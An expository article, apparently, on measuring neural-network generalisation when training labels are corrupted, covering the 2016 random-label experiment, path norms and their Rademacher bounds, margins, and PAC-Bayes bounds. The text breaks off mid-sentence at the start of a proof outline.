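# Path norms and PAC-Bayes bounds as measures of generalisation when training labels are corrupted

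## Corrupted labels and the gap between training and test error

Generalisation means doing well on examples that were not used in training. The models here are neural networks that classify inputs, usually images. A network passes each input through layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, and produces one score for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, usually by stochastic gradient descent, until the predictions fit a set of labelled examples.

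Researchers have proposed dozens of generalisation measures. Each is a number computed from a trained network, or from its architecture and data, that should be small when the network generalises well and large when it does not. Path norms are a family of these measures that add up products of weights along the paths through a network. PAC-Bayes bounds are another family, and they increase with how far training moves a network from a distribution over networks chosen without looking at the data. A hard test for both is to corrupt some of the training labels deliberately and check whether the measures rise as generalisation worsens.

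### Errors, gap and margin

Training error is the fraction of training examples on which the network's prediction differs from the label. Test error is the same fraction on fresh examples from the same source. (The theorems concern the probability of a mistake on a new example, which a finite test set only estimates, but the difference rarely matters in practice.) The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, so a network with 2% training error and 14% test error has a gap of 12 percentage points.

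Papers differ in what they call "generalization error". *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) uses the term for the gap between training and test error, while *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) uses it for test error itself. The difference matters little when a network interpolates, meaning it reaches zero training error even with the wrong labels included, because the gap then equals the test error.

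Two interpolating networks can still differ in their margins. The margin on a training example is the score of its label in the training set, corrupted or not, minus the highest score of any other label. Interpolation makes every margin positive, though some may be barely above zero. To summarise the margins over the whole training set, researchers use a low percentile rather than the minimum, because a single odd image can determine the minimum. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) uses the 10th percentile. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) uses the 5th and reports that any reasonable cut-off between 0.1% and 10% gave similar results.

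The margin matters because error doesn't depend on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying the last layer by ten makes every score and every margin ten times larger but changes no predictions. A measure based on the size of the weights would still increase, unless it took the margin into account.

### How experimenters corrupt labels

The usual method for corrupting labels comes from Zhang and colleagues. Each training image's label is replaced, independently and with probability *p* (the corruption share), by one drawn uniformly from all the classes. The images are unchanged. The replacement happens once, before training, so any wrong label stays the same on every pass through the data.

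A label redrawn at random can match the original, so the share of labels that end up wrong (the flip rate) is smaller than the share redrawn (the corruption share, *p*). The flip rate averages *p*(1 − 1/*k*) with *k* classes. With ten classes, redrawing half the labels makes about 45% of all labels wrong. Redrawing all of them makes about 90% wrong, so about 5,000 labels in a training set of 50,000 images are still correct by chance. With two classes, the flip rate averages half the corruption share, so its average cannot exceed 50%.

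Papers do not always follow this convention. *DivideMix* (2020), which presents a method for training on noisy labels, includes a comparison in which corrupted examples never keep their true labels. "80% noise" on ten classes then means that 80% of labels are wrong, whereas the uniform redraw would make 72% wrong. At 100% noise, labels that are guaranteed to be wrong still carry a little information about the images, while uniformly redrawn labels carry none.

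Some experimenters add badly labelled examples and leave the true labels unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a "confusion set" of randomly labelled ones. The networks fitted every training example, and test error rose as the confusion set grew. This design enlarges the training set while keeping the amount of clean data fixed, whereas the redrawing design reduces the clean data in a training set of fixed size.

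Test error can be measured against correct labels (clean test error) or against labels corrupted in the same way as the training labels (noisy test error). A short formula converts one into the other.

### The random-label experiment of 2016

By 2016 it was well known that neural networks often had far more weights than training examples and generalised anyway. Zhang and colleagues added a control condition. They trained standard architectures on the true labels and on a copy of the data with every label redrawn at random, using the same training settings for both. Since the random labels had no relationship to the images for the networks to learn, one might have expected training to stall.

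The main data set was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. The networks were reduced versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional designs well known at the time, and plain multilayer perceptrons with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. All had between 1.2 and 1.8 million weights, which is small by current standards but many times the number of images. The figures below are for training without explicit regularisation, the usual additions meant to discourage overfitting. Every network reached zero training error on the true labels.

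| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 18.00% | 0% | 89.88% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

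The networks trained on random labels memorised nearly all of them but did not generalise, as their test error matched the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. Training took longer than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

The result also held at the larger scale of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The full Inception V3 network reached 4.8% training error on random labels without any tuning for the task. It labelled 0.11% of the test images correctly, where chance is 0.1%. Turning on dropout and weight decay, two standard regularisers, raised the training error only to about 9%. Regularisation occasionally prevented fitting, as when AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on CIFAR-10's random labels.

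The runs with partly corrupted labels matter most for studying generalisation measures. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of corrupted labels on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the corrupted training set perfectly at every level, while test error rose steadily towards 90%. Inception's gap between training and test error therefore grew from about 14 points to about 90, with the architecture, number of images and training procedure held fixed. At intermediate shares, the networks evidently learned the remaining signal in the labels and memorised the rest.

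Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, recently repeated the experiment with twenty convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initial weights. When trained on true labels, the networks largely agreed with one another on test images. When trained on one shared set of random labels, they agreed on the training images but increasingly disagreed on new ones, even as each grew more confident, and test accuracy stayed near chance throughout. Networks can therefore memorise the same random labels by learning many different functions. These all generalise equally badly, so a sensible measure of generalisation ought to give them similar values.

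### Why network size cannot be the explanation

The classical account of generalisation depends on how rich a set of functions an architecture can express. If that set is small enough relative to the number of examples, then with high probability every function in it has a test error within a small distance ε of its training error, whatever distribution the data come from. Low training error would then imply low test error.

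When Inception was trained on random labels, its training error was 0 and its test error about 90%, so ε in that statement must be at least 0.9. ε depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, which were the same for the true labels. For the network trained on true labels, the theory can therefore guarantee only a test error of at most about 90%, which random guessing already achieves, while the observed test error was 14%.

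The standard measures of richness all have this problem. VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a set of functions can label in every possible way. Neyshabur and colleagues note that for commonly used networks it grows roughly with depth times the number of weights, so it exceeds the number of examples. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the best function in the set can match random plus-or-minus-one labels. The experiment tests nearly the same thing, and a network that can fit random labels perfectly pushes the Rademacher complexity to about 1, its maximum. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labelling of *n* examples with *d* input values each. For CIFAR-10 as they cropped it, this is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in their smallest network.

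Size can be a misleading measure of generalisation, because larger networks sometimes generalise better. When Neyshabur and colleagues repeated an experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, but wider networks had lower test error. Size does determine whether a network can memorise its training labels. Attri and Guth found that fitting random labels required wider networks as the training set grew, whereas networks across a broad range of widths could fit true labels.

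The experiment with random labels also counts against a narrower version of the classical account. In this version, gradient descent may reach only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions that the architecture could express, and what matters is the richness of that subset. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the same training procedure found functions that fit random labels, so the reachable subset is rich too. If it were simple, the high test error on random labels would have come with high training error.

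The experiment does not rule out explanations based on the particular trained network or the labels it was trained on. Sterkenburg and colleagues relay Mikhail Belkin's remark that the random-label results do not yet exclude data-dependent bounds, such as those based on margins. The results do not refute the classical theorems either, because a classical bound can be valid but loose for an interpolating network, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) goes further and argues that nothing here needs rethinking. It notes that a simple polynomial model can also fit noise perfectly and predict well, and that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are much older than the puzzle, already describe such behaviour. Whether they do so for trained networks, with values small enough to be informative, is an empirical question.

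### What a useful measure must do

A measure of generalisation should at least be larger for a network trained on corrupted labels than for the same architecture trained on true ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) republished the experiment in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. For them, the point of the experiment was that a quantity that is the same in both cases cannot measure generalisation, because it does not distinguish learning from memorising. Parameter count fails this test because it depends only on the architecture.

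A measure should also rise with the share of corrupted labels, since test error does. Otherwise, it could separate the two extremes of corruption and still stay flat or fluctuate between them. Valle-Pérez and Louis say more generally that predicted error should follow true error whenever the data set changes, and label corruption is one of their examples.

These two demands are easier to meet than they seem. Training time would meet them, because it also rises with the share of corrupted labels. Labels that are harder to fit increase many quantities at once, and some of these may be unrelated to test error. Jiang and colleagues warn that training on different portions of random labels changes the data set artificially, and that a correlation found this way may not hold in ordinary cases.

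Moderate changes to the learning rate, the optimiser or the stopping point often leave a network's test error almost unchanged. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) argue that a measure which captures what drives performance should be about as steady under the same changes. (This is a different Zhang from the one on the 2016 paper.) The measure can change a little, but the change must be small compared with the change caused by corrupting the labels. Otherwise, its value reflects the training recipe more than the labels.

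Zhang and colleagues had already fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, in effect a linear model on transformed inputs, and got 1.2% test error from a solution with a norm of about 220. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 and the test error halved. The two norms are not strictly comparable because the inputs had changed, but choosing the model with the smaller norm would have meant choosing the one that generalised worse.

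### Guarantees and correlates

A measure can be related to low error by proof or by observation. A generalisation bound is a theorem that, with probability of at least (say) 95% over the random draw of the training set, test error is no higher than a certificate, a number computed from the training data and the network. A correlate is a quantity that has tended to rise and fall with the gap between training and test error in the networks tested.

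A generalisation guarantee can apply to a single network even when the architecture as a whole is too rich for a useful one. Neyshabur and colleagues describe taking the measure's value for the trained network, considering only networks whose value is no larger, and bounding the richness of that restricted set. If training on true labels tends to produce networks with low values, the set may be small enough for a useful bound.

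A proven bound on test error meets one of the requirements automatically. If training and test labels are both drawn uniformly at random from ten classes, every classifier has 90% error on the noisy test labels, so any bound below 90% is false. A method that certifies 20% error on true labels must therefore give a much larger value on random ones, except for the small probability with which the bound is allowed to fail. A measure that only correlates with generalisation need not behave this way, so it has to be tested by experiment.

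A proven bound can still be uninformative. The bound "test error is at most 100%" holds, unchanged, whatever share of the labels is corrupted, and bounds no better than that are called vacuous. Jiang and colleagues judged in 2019 that almost all existing bounds were vacuous on the deep learning tasks of the day, and that their proofs were therefore no evidence that the quantities in them explain generalisation. Zhang and Louis likewise prefer to treat most such bounds as diagnostics for comparing networks. In practice, the plotted quantity is often not the bound itself. Neyshabur and colleagues, for instance, drop the factors that depend only on depth or width before they compare norms. This doesn't affect comparisons among networks of one architecture, but the plotted values are no longer guaranteed limits on test error.

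## The path norm and the bound behind it

A network has the same size whether its training labels are true or random, so a useful measure has to depend on the values of the weights. The path norm does this by multiplying the weights along each route from an input to an output. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) introduced it for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise.

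### Definition and a worked example

A path starts at one input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at one output. Its value is the product of the weights along it. The ℓ1 path norm is the sum of the magnitudes of all the path values. The ℓ2 path norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, though many papers use its square.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units (A and B) and one output. Unit A has incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 3. Unit B has incoming weights 0 and 1 and outgoing weight 1. The two paths through A have values 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the two through B have values 0 and 1. The ℓ1 path norm is 3 + 6 + 0 + 1 = 10, and the squared ℓ2 path norm is 9 + 36 + 0 + 1 = 46.

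The path norm is designed to count a large weight into a unit only if that unit can affect the network's output. If A's outgoing weight were 0, its incoming weights could be a million without adding to the path norm. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, would still count them.

The ℓ1 path norm also limits how steep the network's function can be. If no input changes by more than some amount, the output changes by at most that amount times the ℓ1 path norm. The example reaches this limit, since moving both inputs from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 10. If B's outgoing weight were −1, the output would rise only to 8, but the path norm would still be 10 because it doesn't account for paths that cancel.

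### Computing the norm in one forward pass

Networks of practical size have too many paths to list. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) trained networks on MNIST's 784-pixel images with two hidden layers of 4,000 units and ten outputs. Such a network has about 19 million weights but roughly 125 billion paths (784 × 4,000 × 4,000 × 10).

The sum over paths can be computed layer by layer. The squared ℓ2 path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and every input is one. In the example, A receives 1 + 4 = 5 and B receives 0 + 1 = 1, so the output is 9 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 46. The ℓ1 path norm uses the absolute value of each weight instead of its square, so A receives 3, B receives 1, and the output is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10.

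This works because the value at each unit is the total for all the paths that lead to it, and multiplying by the next weight extends all of those paths at once. None of these values is negative, so the ReLUs don't change them. The computation takes about as much compute as classifying a single image.

### Rescaling and per-unit norms

If the weighted sum entering a ReLU becomes ten times larger, so does its output. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Doing this to A gives it incoming weights 10 and 20 and outgoing weight 0.3. The product of the weights along each path through A doesn't change, so both path norms stay the same, but the sum of squared weights rises from 16 to about 502.

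Such changes do affect ordinary training. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur and colleagues started stochastic gradient descent from a random network and from a rescaled copy that computed the same function, and training went far worse from the copy. Their own optimiser, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the other weights on the paths through it, gave identical training curves from both starting points.

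The table shows three versions of the example network that all compute the same function. In the balanced version, the absolute values of each hidden unit's incoming weights add up to 1, so A's incoming weights are 1/3 and 2/3 and its outgoing weight is 9.

| Quantity | Original | A rescaled by 10 | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 path norm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squared ℓ2 path norm | 46 | 46 | 46 |
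| Sum of squared weights | 16 | 502.09 | 83.56 |
| Product of per-unit ℓ1 norms | 12 | 39 | 10 |

The last row comes from per-unit regularisation, an older approach that limits the norm of the weights entering each unit. For a layered network, the measure is the product of the largest incoming norms in each layer. In the original network, the incoming ℓ1 norms are 3 for A, 1 for B and 4 for the output, so the product is 3 × 4 = 12. The product can never be smaller than the path norm, because it uses the largest incoming norm in a layer for every unit in that layer.

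Balancing removes the difference by dividing each hidden unit's incoming weights by their norm and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number, starting with the lowest hidden layer. (A unit with no incoming weight contributes nothing and can be dropped.) Every hidden unit then has an incoming norm of 1, the rest of the scale has moved into the output weights, and the product equals the path norm. So in a layered network, limiting the path norm to some value allows exactly the same functions as limiting the per-unit product to that value, and a theorem about one limit applies to the other.

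The equality can fail when connections skip layers, because paths then differ in length. But *Norm-Based Capacity Control* shows that some layered network of the same depth, if it can be as wide as necessary, computes the same function with a per-unit product no larger than the path norm. Limiting the path norm therefore also limits the smallest such product, as a bound requires.

### From the norm to a bound on error

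The bound relies on the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions. Each of *n* training inputs is given a sign, +1 or −1, by a coin toss. For each function in the class, we multiply its output on each input by that input's sign, average the products and take the absolute value. The Rademacher complexity is the largest such value in the class, averaged over all possible outcomes of the *n* tosses.

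Rademacher complexity is relevant to generalisation because a training set and a second sample from the same source are interchangeable before training. Randomly swapping examples between the two samples gives each difference in loss a random sign. If some function in the class could do much better on one sample than on the other, the class would also be good at matching random signs. With high probability, the gap between average test loss and average training loss is therefore at most about twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, plus a term that shrinks as 1/√*n*, for all functions in the class simultaneously.

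The class consists of all networks with a given wiring and a path norm of at most *r*. In the simplest case there are no hidden layers, so the function is a weighted sum of *D* inputs, and the weights have an ℓ1 norm of at most *r*. The sum matches the random signs best when all the weight is on the input that agrees with them most. This chance agreement is weak, so if no input exceeds *B* in absolute value, the complexity is at most 2*rB*√(log(2*D*)/*n*).

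Hidden layers are then added one at a time. After balancing, each hidden unit takes a weighted combination of the units below it, with weights whose ℓ1 norm is 1. Such a combination cannot match random signs better than the best single unit in the layer below (or its negative), so having more units to choose from does not help. Passing the result through a ReLU can increase the complexity, but at most by a factor of 2. For a network with *d* layers of weights and one output, Neyshabur and colleagues arrive at

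complexity ≤ 2^(*d*−1) × *r* × 2*B*√(log(2*D*)/*n*).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 inputs scaled to at most 1, so the last factor is about 0.026. For a network with three layers of weights, the bound on the complexity is roughly a tenth of the path norm, so it exceeds 1 once the path norm is above 9 or 10.

The steepness limit described earlier is not enough to give this bound. Generic bounds for functions of limited steepness shrink only as *n* to the power −1/*D*. With CIFAR-10's dimensions, that factor is about 0.997, compared with 0.004 for 1/√*n*. The path norm gives a better result because it restricts how the function is built as well as how steep it is.

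### Where depth and width enter

The factor 2^(*d*−1) grows exponentially with depth. In 2015 it was not known whether a ReLU bound of this kind could avoid it, and Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro gave a small counterexample showing that their own layer-by-layer argument could not. *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) describes later proofs that do avoid it. Golowich and colleagues (2018) applied an exponential function to the fit with the random signs before removing the layers. Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but outside the exponential, so taking a logarithm at the end turns 2^*d* into *d* log 2. After some optimisation, the original exponential factor is replaced by one proportional to the square root of the depth. Barron and Klusowski (2019) obtained the same improvement for the ℓ1 path norm.

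For 152 layers, this replaces a factor of about 6 × 10^45 with one of about 12. A recent survey, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), gives a similar norm-based bound that grows with the square root of depth and does not depend on width. The size-based bound it uses for comparison grows in proportion to width times depth.

Width is harder to remove from bounds based on the ℓ2 path norm. Suppose 100 identical copies replace unit A in the example, each with outgoing weight 0.03. The function and the ℓ1 path norm stay the same, since each copy contributes a hundredth of what A did. The squared ℓ2 path norm falls from 46 to 1.45, because squaring reduces each copy's contribution to a ten-thousandth of A's.

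Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro used a construction like this to prove that, for networks with more than two layers, limiting an ℓ*p* path norm with *p* above 1 cannot ensure generalisation unless the width is also limited. Adding enough copies makes the norm arbitrarily small, while the network can still fit any labels. Their bound for the ℓ2 version therefore includes a factor of √*H* for each hidden layer, where *H* is the width.

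The ℓ1 path norm depends on a network's weights, not only on the function it computes. Adding two identical hidden units with outgoing weights 5 and −5 leaves every output unchanged but increases the norm. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, point out this dependence and regard it as the reason the path norm is a meaningful measure of a model's complexity. That view seems too favourable, because a bound on test error concerns the function. The tightest value available is therefore the smallest path norm among all the networks that compute that function, and nobody calculates this minimum for a trained network.

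### Why researchers divide by the margin

Dividing by the margin removes the effect of the scores' scale and also solves a problem in the proof. The Rademacher argument requires a loss that changes gradually, but the error jumps from 0 to 1 as a score crosses the decision boundary.

The standard device is to replace the jump with a ramp. An example costs 1 if its margin is zero or negative, nothing if its margin is at least some chosen value γ, and an amount in between otherwise. The ramp has slope 1/γ, which multiplies the complexity term. The resulting bound has the form

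test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + constant × path norm / (γ√*n*),

where the constant depends on the architecture and the size of the inputs. Gonon and colleagues prove a version for the expected test error. Multiplying both outgoing weights in the example by ten would raise the ℓ1 path norm from 10 to 100 but leave its ratio to the margin unchanged.

A larger γ shrinks the second term but counts more training examples as failures. This trade-off is one way to understand why experimenters set γ at a low percentile of the margins. At the 5th percentile, the first term is about 5%.

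Without the division, comparisons between trained networks would mean little. Networks usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the correct scores grow, even after every prediction is right. Neyshabur and colleagues note in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that the norm at the end of training mostly reflects how long the optimiser ran.

They express the bounds as capacities, meaning roughly how many examples a class needs before training and test error come close together. Capacity grows with the square of the complexity:

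- For the ℓ1 path norm, double every weight, add up the sizes of the path values, square the total and divide by γ².
- For the squared ℓ2 path norm, multiply each squared weight by four times the width of the layer it enters, add up the products along all the paths and divide by γ².

The worked network gives 1,600/γ² for the ℓ1 version and 1,472/γ² for the ℓ2 version. Researchers usually plot a simpler quantity. For the ℓ2 path norm, Neyshabur and colleagues plotted the squared norm divided by γ², which would be 46/γ² for the worked network. In their experiments, this quantity was higher after training on random labels than on true ones.

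### Paths that share weights

Path values are not independent. A single hidden unit with three inputs and two outputs has five weights and six paths, but the values of four suitably chosen paths determine the other two. For instance, the path from input 2 to output 2 equals (input 1 to output 2) × (input 2 to output 1) ÷ (input 1 to output 1). In the MNIST network with 125 billion paths, the values of about one in every 6,500 paths would determine the rest.

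The path norm is the same whether a network reuses features or duplicates them. If a hidden unit feeds several later units, giving each of them its own copy of that unit leaves every path value unchanged, even though the network now has many more weights to adjust. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro saw this as a shortcoming, since feature reuse is one of the supposed strengths of deep networks.

Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, tried to correct for the dependence. They select a set of basis paths whose values determine all other path values through multiplication and division. Some basis paths appear only in denominators, so a value close to zero would make other path values very large. The basis-path norm is the largest of the sizes of the basis paths that appear in numerators and the absolute logarithms of those that appear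 only in denominators. The logarithm penalises values far from 1 in either direction.

Experiments on MNIST compared measures based on the basis-path norm and the ordinary path norm across networks of different shapes. With two hidden layers, test error was lowest at 512 units per layer and rose slightly in the widest networks. The basis-path measure was also lowest at 512 units, while the path-norm measure kept falling as width increased. With 32 units per layer, test error was lowest at three hidden layers, but the path-norm measure wrongly predicted better generalisation at four to six.

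However, the basis-path norm does not improve the guarantee. The proof uses it to put an upper limit on the ordinary path norm, then inserts that limit into the 2015 bound, so the result cannot be tighter than using the ordinary path norm directly. The width factor also remains. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, trained on 60,000 images, the bound is above 500 even if the inputs and the final classifier's weights have length 1. The evidence for the basis-path norm is that it followed test error in these experiments, which covered small networks on an easy data set.

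### Skip connections, pooling and batch normalisation

Most image classifiers contain parts that the original definition did not cover. Gonon and colleagues extended the ℓ1 path norm and its bound to these in 2023, treating a network as any arrangement of units without loops:

- A skip connection carries a signal past one or more layers, so it simply adds shorter paths.
- A bias, the constant that a unit adds to its input, acts like a weight from an extra input fixed at 1.
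- Average pooling replaces a patch of *k* values with their mean, which is a sum with weights 1/*k*.
- Max-pooling passes on only the largest value in a patch. All the paths through it still count, with weight 1.
- Batch normalisation rescales and shifts signals using statistics gathered in training. A trained network applies fixed values, so Gonon and colleagues treat it as an ordinary layer of weights and biases without a ReLU.

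The simple forward-pass calculation gives the wrong path norm for networks with max-pooling. If two inputs of 1 enter a max-pooling unit, it outputs 1, although two paths run through it and the ℓ1 path norm is 2. Replacing the maximum with a sum during the calculation fixes this. The toolkit does not cover the attention mechanism central to transformers, nor does it cover smooth alternatives to the ReLU, for which the rescaling argument fails.

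With these definitions, Gonon and colleagues could evaluate the bound on ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers with skip connections, trained on ImageNet. Everything in the bound apart from the path norm and the steepness of the loss came to 0.088 for the 18-layer ResNet and 0.23 for the 152-layer one. For the 18-layer network, the bound could be informative only if its ℓ1 path norm were about 10 or less.

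The actual value was 1.3 × 10^30. The deeper ResNets had values too large for 32-bit arithmetic, which can represent numbers up to about 3 × 10^38. Even after dividing by the margin, no choice of γ gave an informative bound on the error rate. The path norm never exceeds the corresponding product of layer norms, so replacing it with that product could only loosen the bound.

The ℓ2 path norm of the same 18-layer network was only about 250. The two numbers are compatible because the network has so many paths, at least 10^55 by a standard inequality between the norms, and nearly all of them have tiny values. Gonon and colleagues suggest looking for bounds based on ℓ2 and higher versions of the path norm. But the copying argument means any such bound must also include the width, which could cancel much of the improvement.

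Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero and retrains the rest, was more successful. After 19 rounds, the 18-layer network's ℓ1 path norm had fallen to about 10^17. For the first 11 rounds, test accuracy exceeded the full network's. Networks with similar accuracy can thus have path norms that differ by many orders of magnitude, though the bound was vacuous even for the smallest of these norms.

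The bound is loose partly because it treats every path as active at once. For a given image, many ReLUs output zero and block the paths through them, and positive and negative paths partly cancel. The bound doesn't account for either effect, or for convolutional layers using the same weights at many positions in the image.

A follow-up paper, *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024), uses the difference between two networks' path values to bound how far apart their outputs can be. The bound helps estimate how much pruning or rounding a network's weights can change its outputs.

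### Shallow networks and distance from initialisation

The theory works best for networks with one hidden layer. Li and colleagues studied these networks on regression with noisy data, adding a penalty on the ℓ1 path norm. They proved that the error shrinks with the number of examples about as fast as any method could achieve, up to logarithmic factors. The result covers functions that an infinitely wide network can represent with a finite version of the same norm, as well as some classes of smooth functions.

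Work on shallow networks often mixes the two norms by taking the ℓ2 norm of each hidden unit's incoming weights, multiplying it by the size of the unit's outgoing weight, and summing over the units. For the worked network, this gives 3 × √5 + 1 × 1, or about 7.7. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) uses a mixed norm for deeper networks too, and reports that its conclusions also hold for the pure ℓ1 version.

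Training starts from random weights that are often larger than the changes training makes to them, so a norm of the final weights includes a lot that the network did not learn from the data. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, remove most of this excess by measuring how far each hidden unit's incoming weights moved. They multiply that distance by the size of the unit's outgoing weight and add up the results. If A's incoming weights started at (1, 1.8) and B's at (0, 1.1), then A moved by 0.2 and B by 0.1, and the new norm is 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7 instead of 7.7.

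The change that brings this gain also removes rescaling invariance. If A's final weights are rescaled by a factor of ten and its starting weights are not, the norm rises from 0.7 to about 6.2, although the function is the same. The norm stays the same only if the starting weights are rescaled too.

Lei and Xie's bound has one term for this norm and another for the random features that the hidden units compute before training. Under a common initialisation, the second term does not grow with width, and the bound otherwise depends on width only through logarithms. The proof also covers activation functions other than the ReLU. Lei and Xie also proved a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity, which shows that their analysis of this class of networks is tight up to a logarithmic factor.

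They computed the bound for two easy problems, telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, with about 13,000 images, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. The networks had from 64 hidden units up to 262,144 for MNIST and 131,072 for CIFAR-10, so the largest had over 200 million weights. The comparison included a bound based on the standard path norm and several based on other measures of distance from initialisation. Only their bound stayed below 1 in every setting.

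A bound below 1 is a modest result on a two-class problem, where guessing gets half the answers right. Lei and Xie also stopped training once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. Fitting every corrupted label would take longer, and the extra training could move the weights much further from their initial values.

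## PAC-Bayes bounds and the measures derived from them

Lei and Xie's norm depends on how far training moved each hidden unit's weights. PAC-Bayes bounds also depend on how far training moved the network, but they compare that distance with how much random noise the weights can tolerate. A weight that moved by 0.01 adds little to the bound if the network still fits its training labels after noise of size 0.1, but a lot if noise of size 0.001 ruins the fit.

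PAC-Bayes theory deals with randomised networks, which draw new weights from a distribution for each prediction. An experimenter picks one distribution, the prior *P*, before seeing the training data and another, the posterior *Q*, afterwards. Despite the names, *Q* doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule.

### The theorem in two forms

The KL divergence KL(*Q*‖*P*) measures how far the posterior *Q* has moved from the prior *P*. It is the average, in nats, of ln(*q*(*w*)/*p*(*w*)) over networks *w* drawn from *Q*, where *q* and *p* are the probability densities of *Q* and *P*.

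Suppose *Q* is *P* restricted to a set of networks that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under *P*. Every network in the set is 1,000 times as probable under *Q* as under *P*, so the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The marginal-likelihood PAC-Bayes bound uses a posterior of this kind. Under a smooth prior, a single network has probability zero, so a posterior concentrated on one network would have an infinite divergence. The theorem therefore needs a posterior with some spread.

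The theorem also uses the KL divergence between two error rates *q* and *p*, written with small letters:

kl(*q*‖*p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they separate. David McAllester proved the original PAC-Bayes theorem in the late 1990s, and John Langford and Matthias Seeger gave it the sharper form that Dziugaite and Roy use in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). Fix a prior *P* and a failure probability δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of *n* training examples, every posterior *Q* satisfies

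kl(training error of *Q* ‖ test error of *Q*) ≤ (KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(*n*/δ)) / (*n* − 1).

The errors of *Q* are averages over networks drawn from it. The probability 1 − δ is over the draw of the training set, which may be unrepresentative, and not over the draws of networks.

No simple formula turns this into a limit on test error, but a computer can find the largest test error that satisfies the inequality. The more familiar square-root form, associated with McAllester, follows from the fact that 2(*q* − *p*)² is never larger than kl(*q*‖*p*):

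test error of *Q* ≤ training error of *Q* + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(*n*/δ)) / (2(*n* − 1))).

With 50,000 examples, a δ of 5% and a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, the right-hand side of the binary form is about 0.1. If the posterior's training error is zero, the binary form bounds its test error at about 9.5% and the square-root form at 22%. If the training error is 10%, the bounds are 28% and 32%. The square-root form is loosest for networks that fit their training data, but it is easier to optimise. Dziugaite and Roy minimise it during training and compute the binary form at the end.

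With ten classes and fully random labels, test error on noisy labels is always 90%. The theorem then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a posterior that fits the training labels perfectly has a KL divergence of at least about 2.3 nats per example, or 115,000 nats for 50,000 images. The bound per example is ln 10, the information in a random choice among ten labels.

Because the inequality holds for every posterior at once, an experimenter can use all the training data to choose *Q*, even by minimising the bound. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) cites this as an advantage over setting examples aside for testing. However, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that for neural networks, a held-out test set still gives considerably tighter estimates than the best PAC-Bayes certificates.

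### Why the prior has to come first

If the prior *P* could depend on the training data, an experimenter could train a network on random labels, choose a narrow *Q* around the trained weights and set *P* equal to *Q*. The KL divergence would be zero and the training error close to zero. The formula would then give a tiny upper bound on the test error, even though the true test error is 90%.

The proof shows where the argument breaks. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be* traces a common series of steps through PAC-Bayes proofs, which in outline run as follows:

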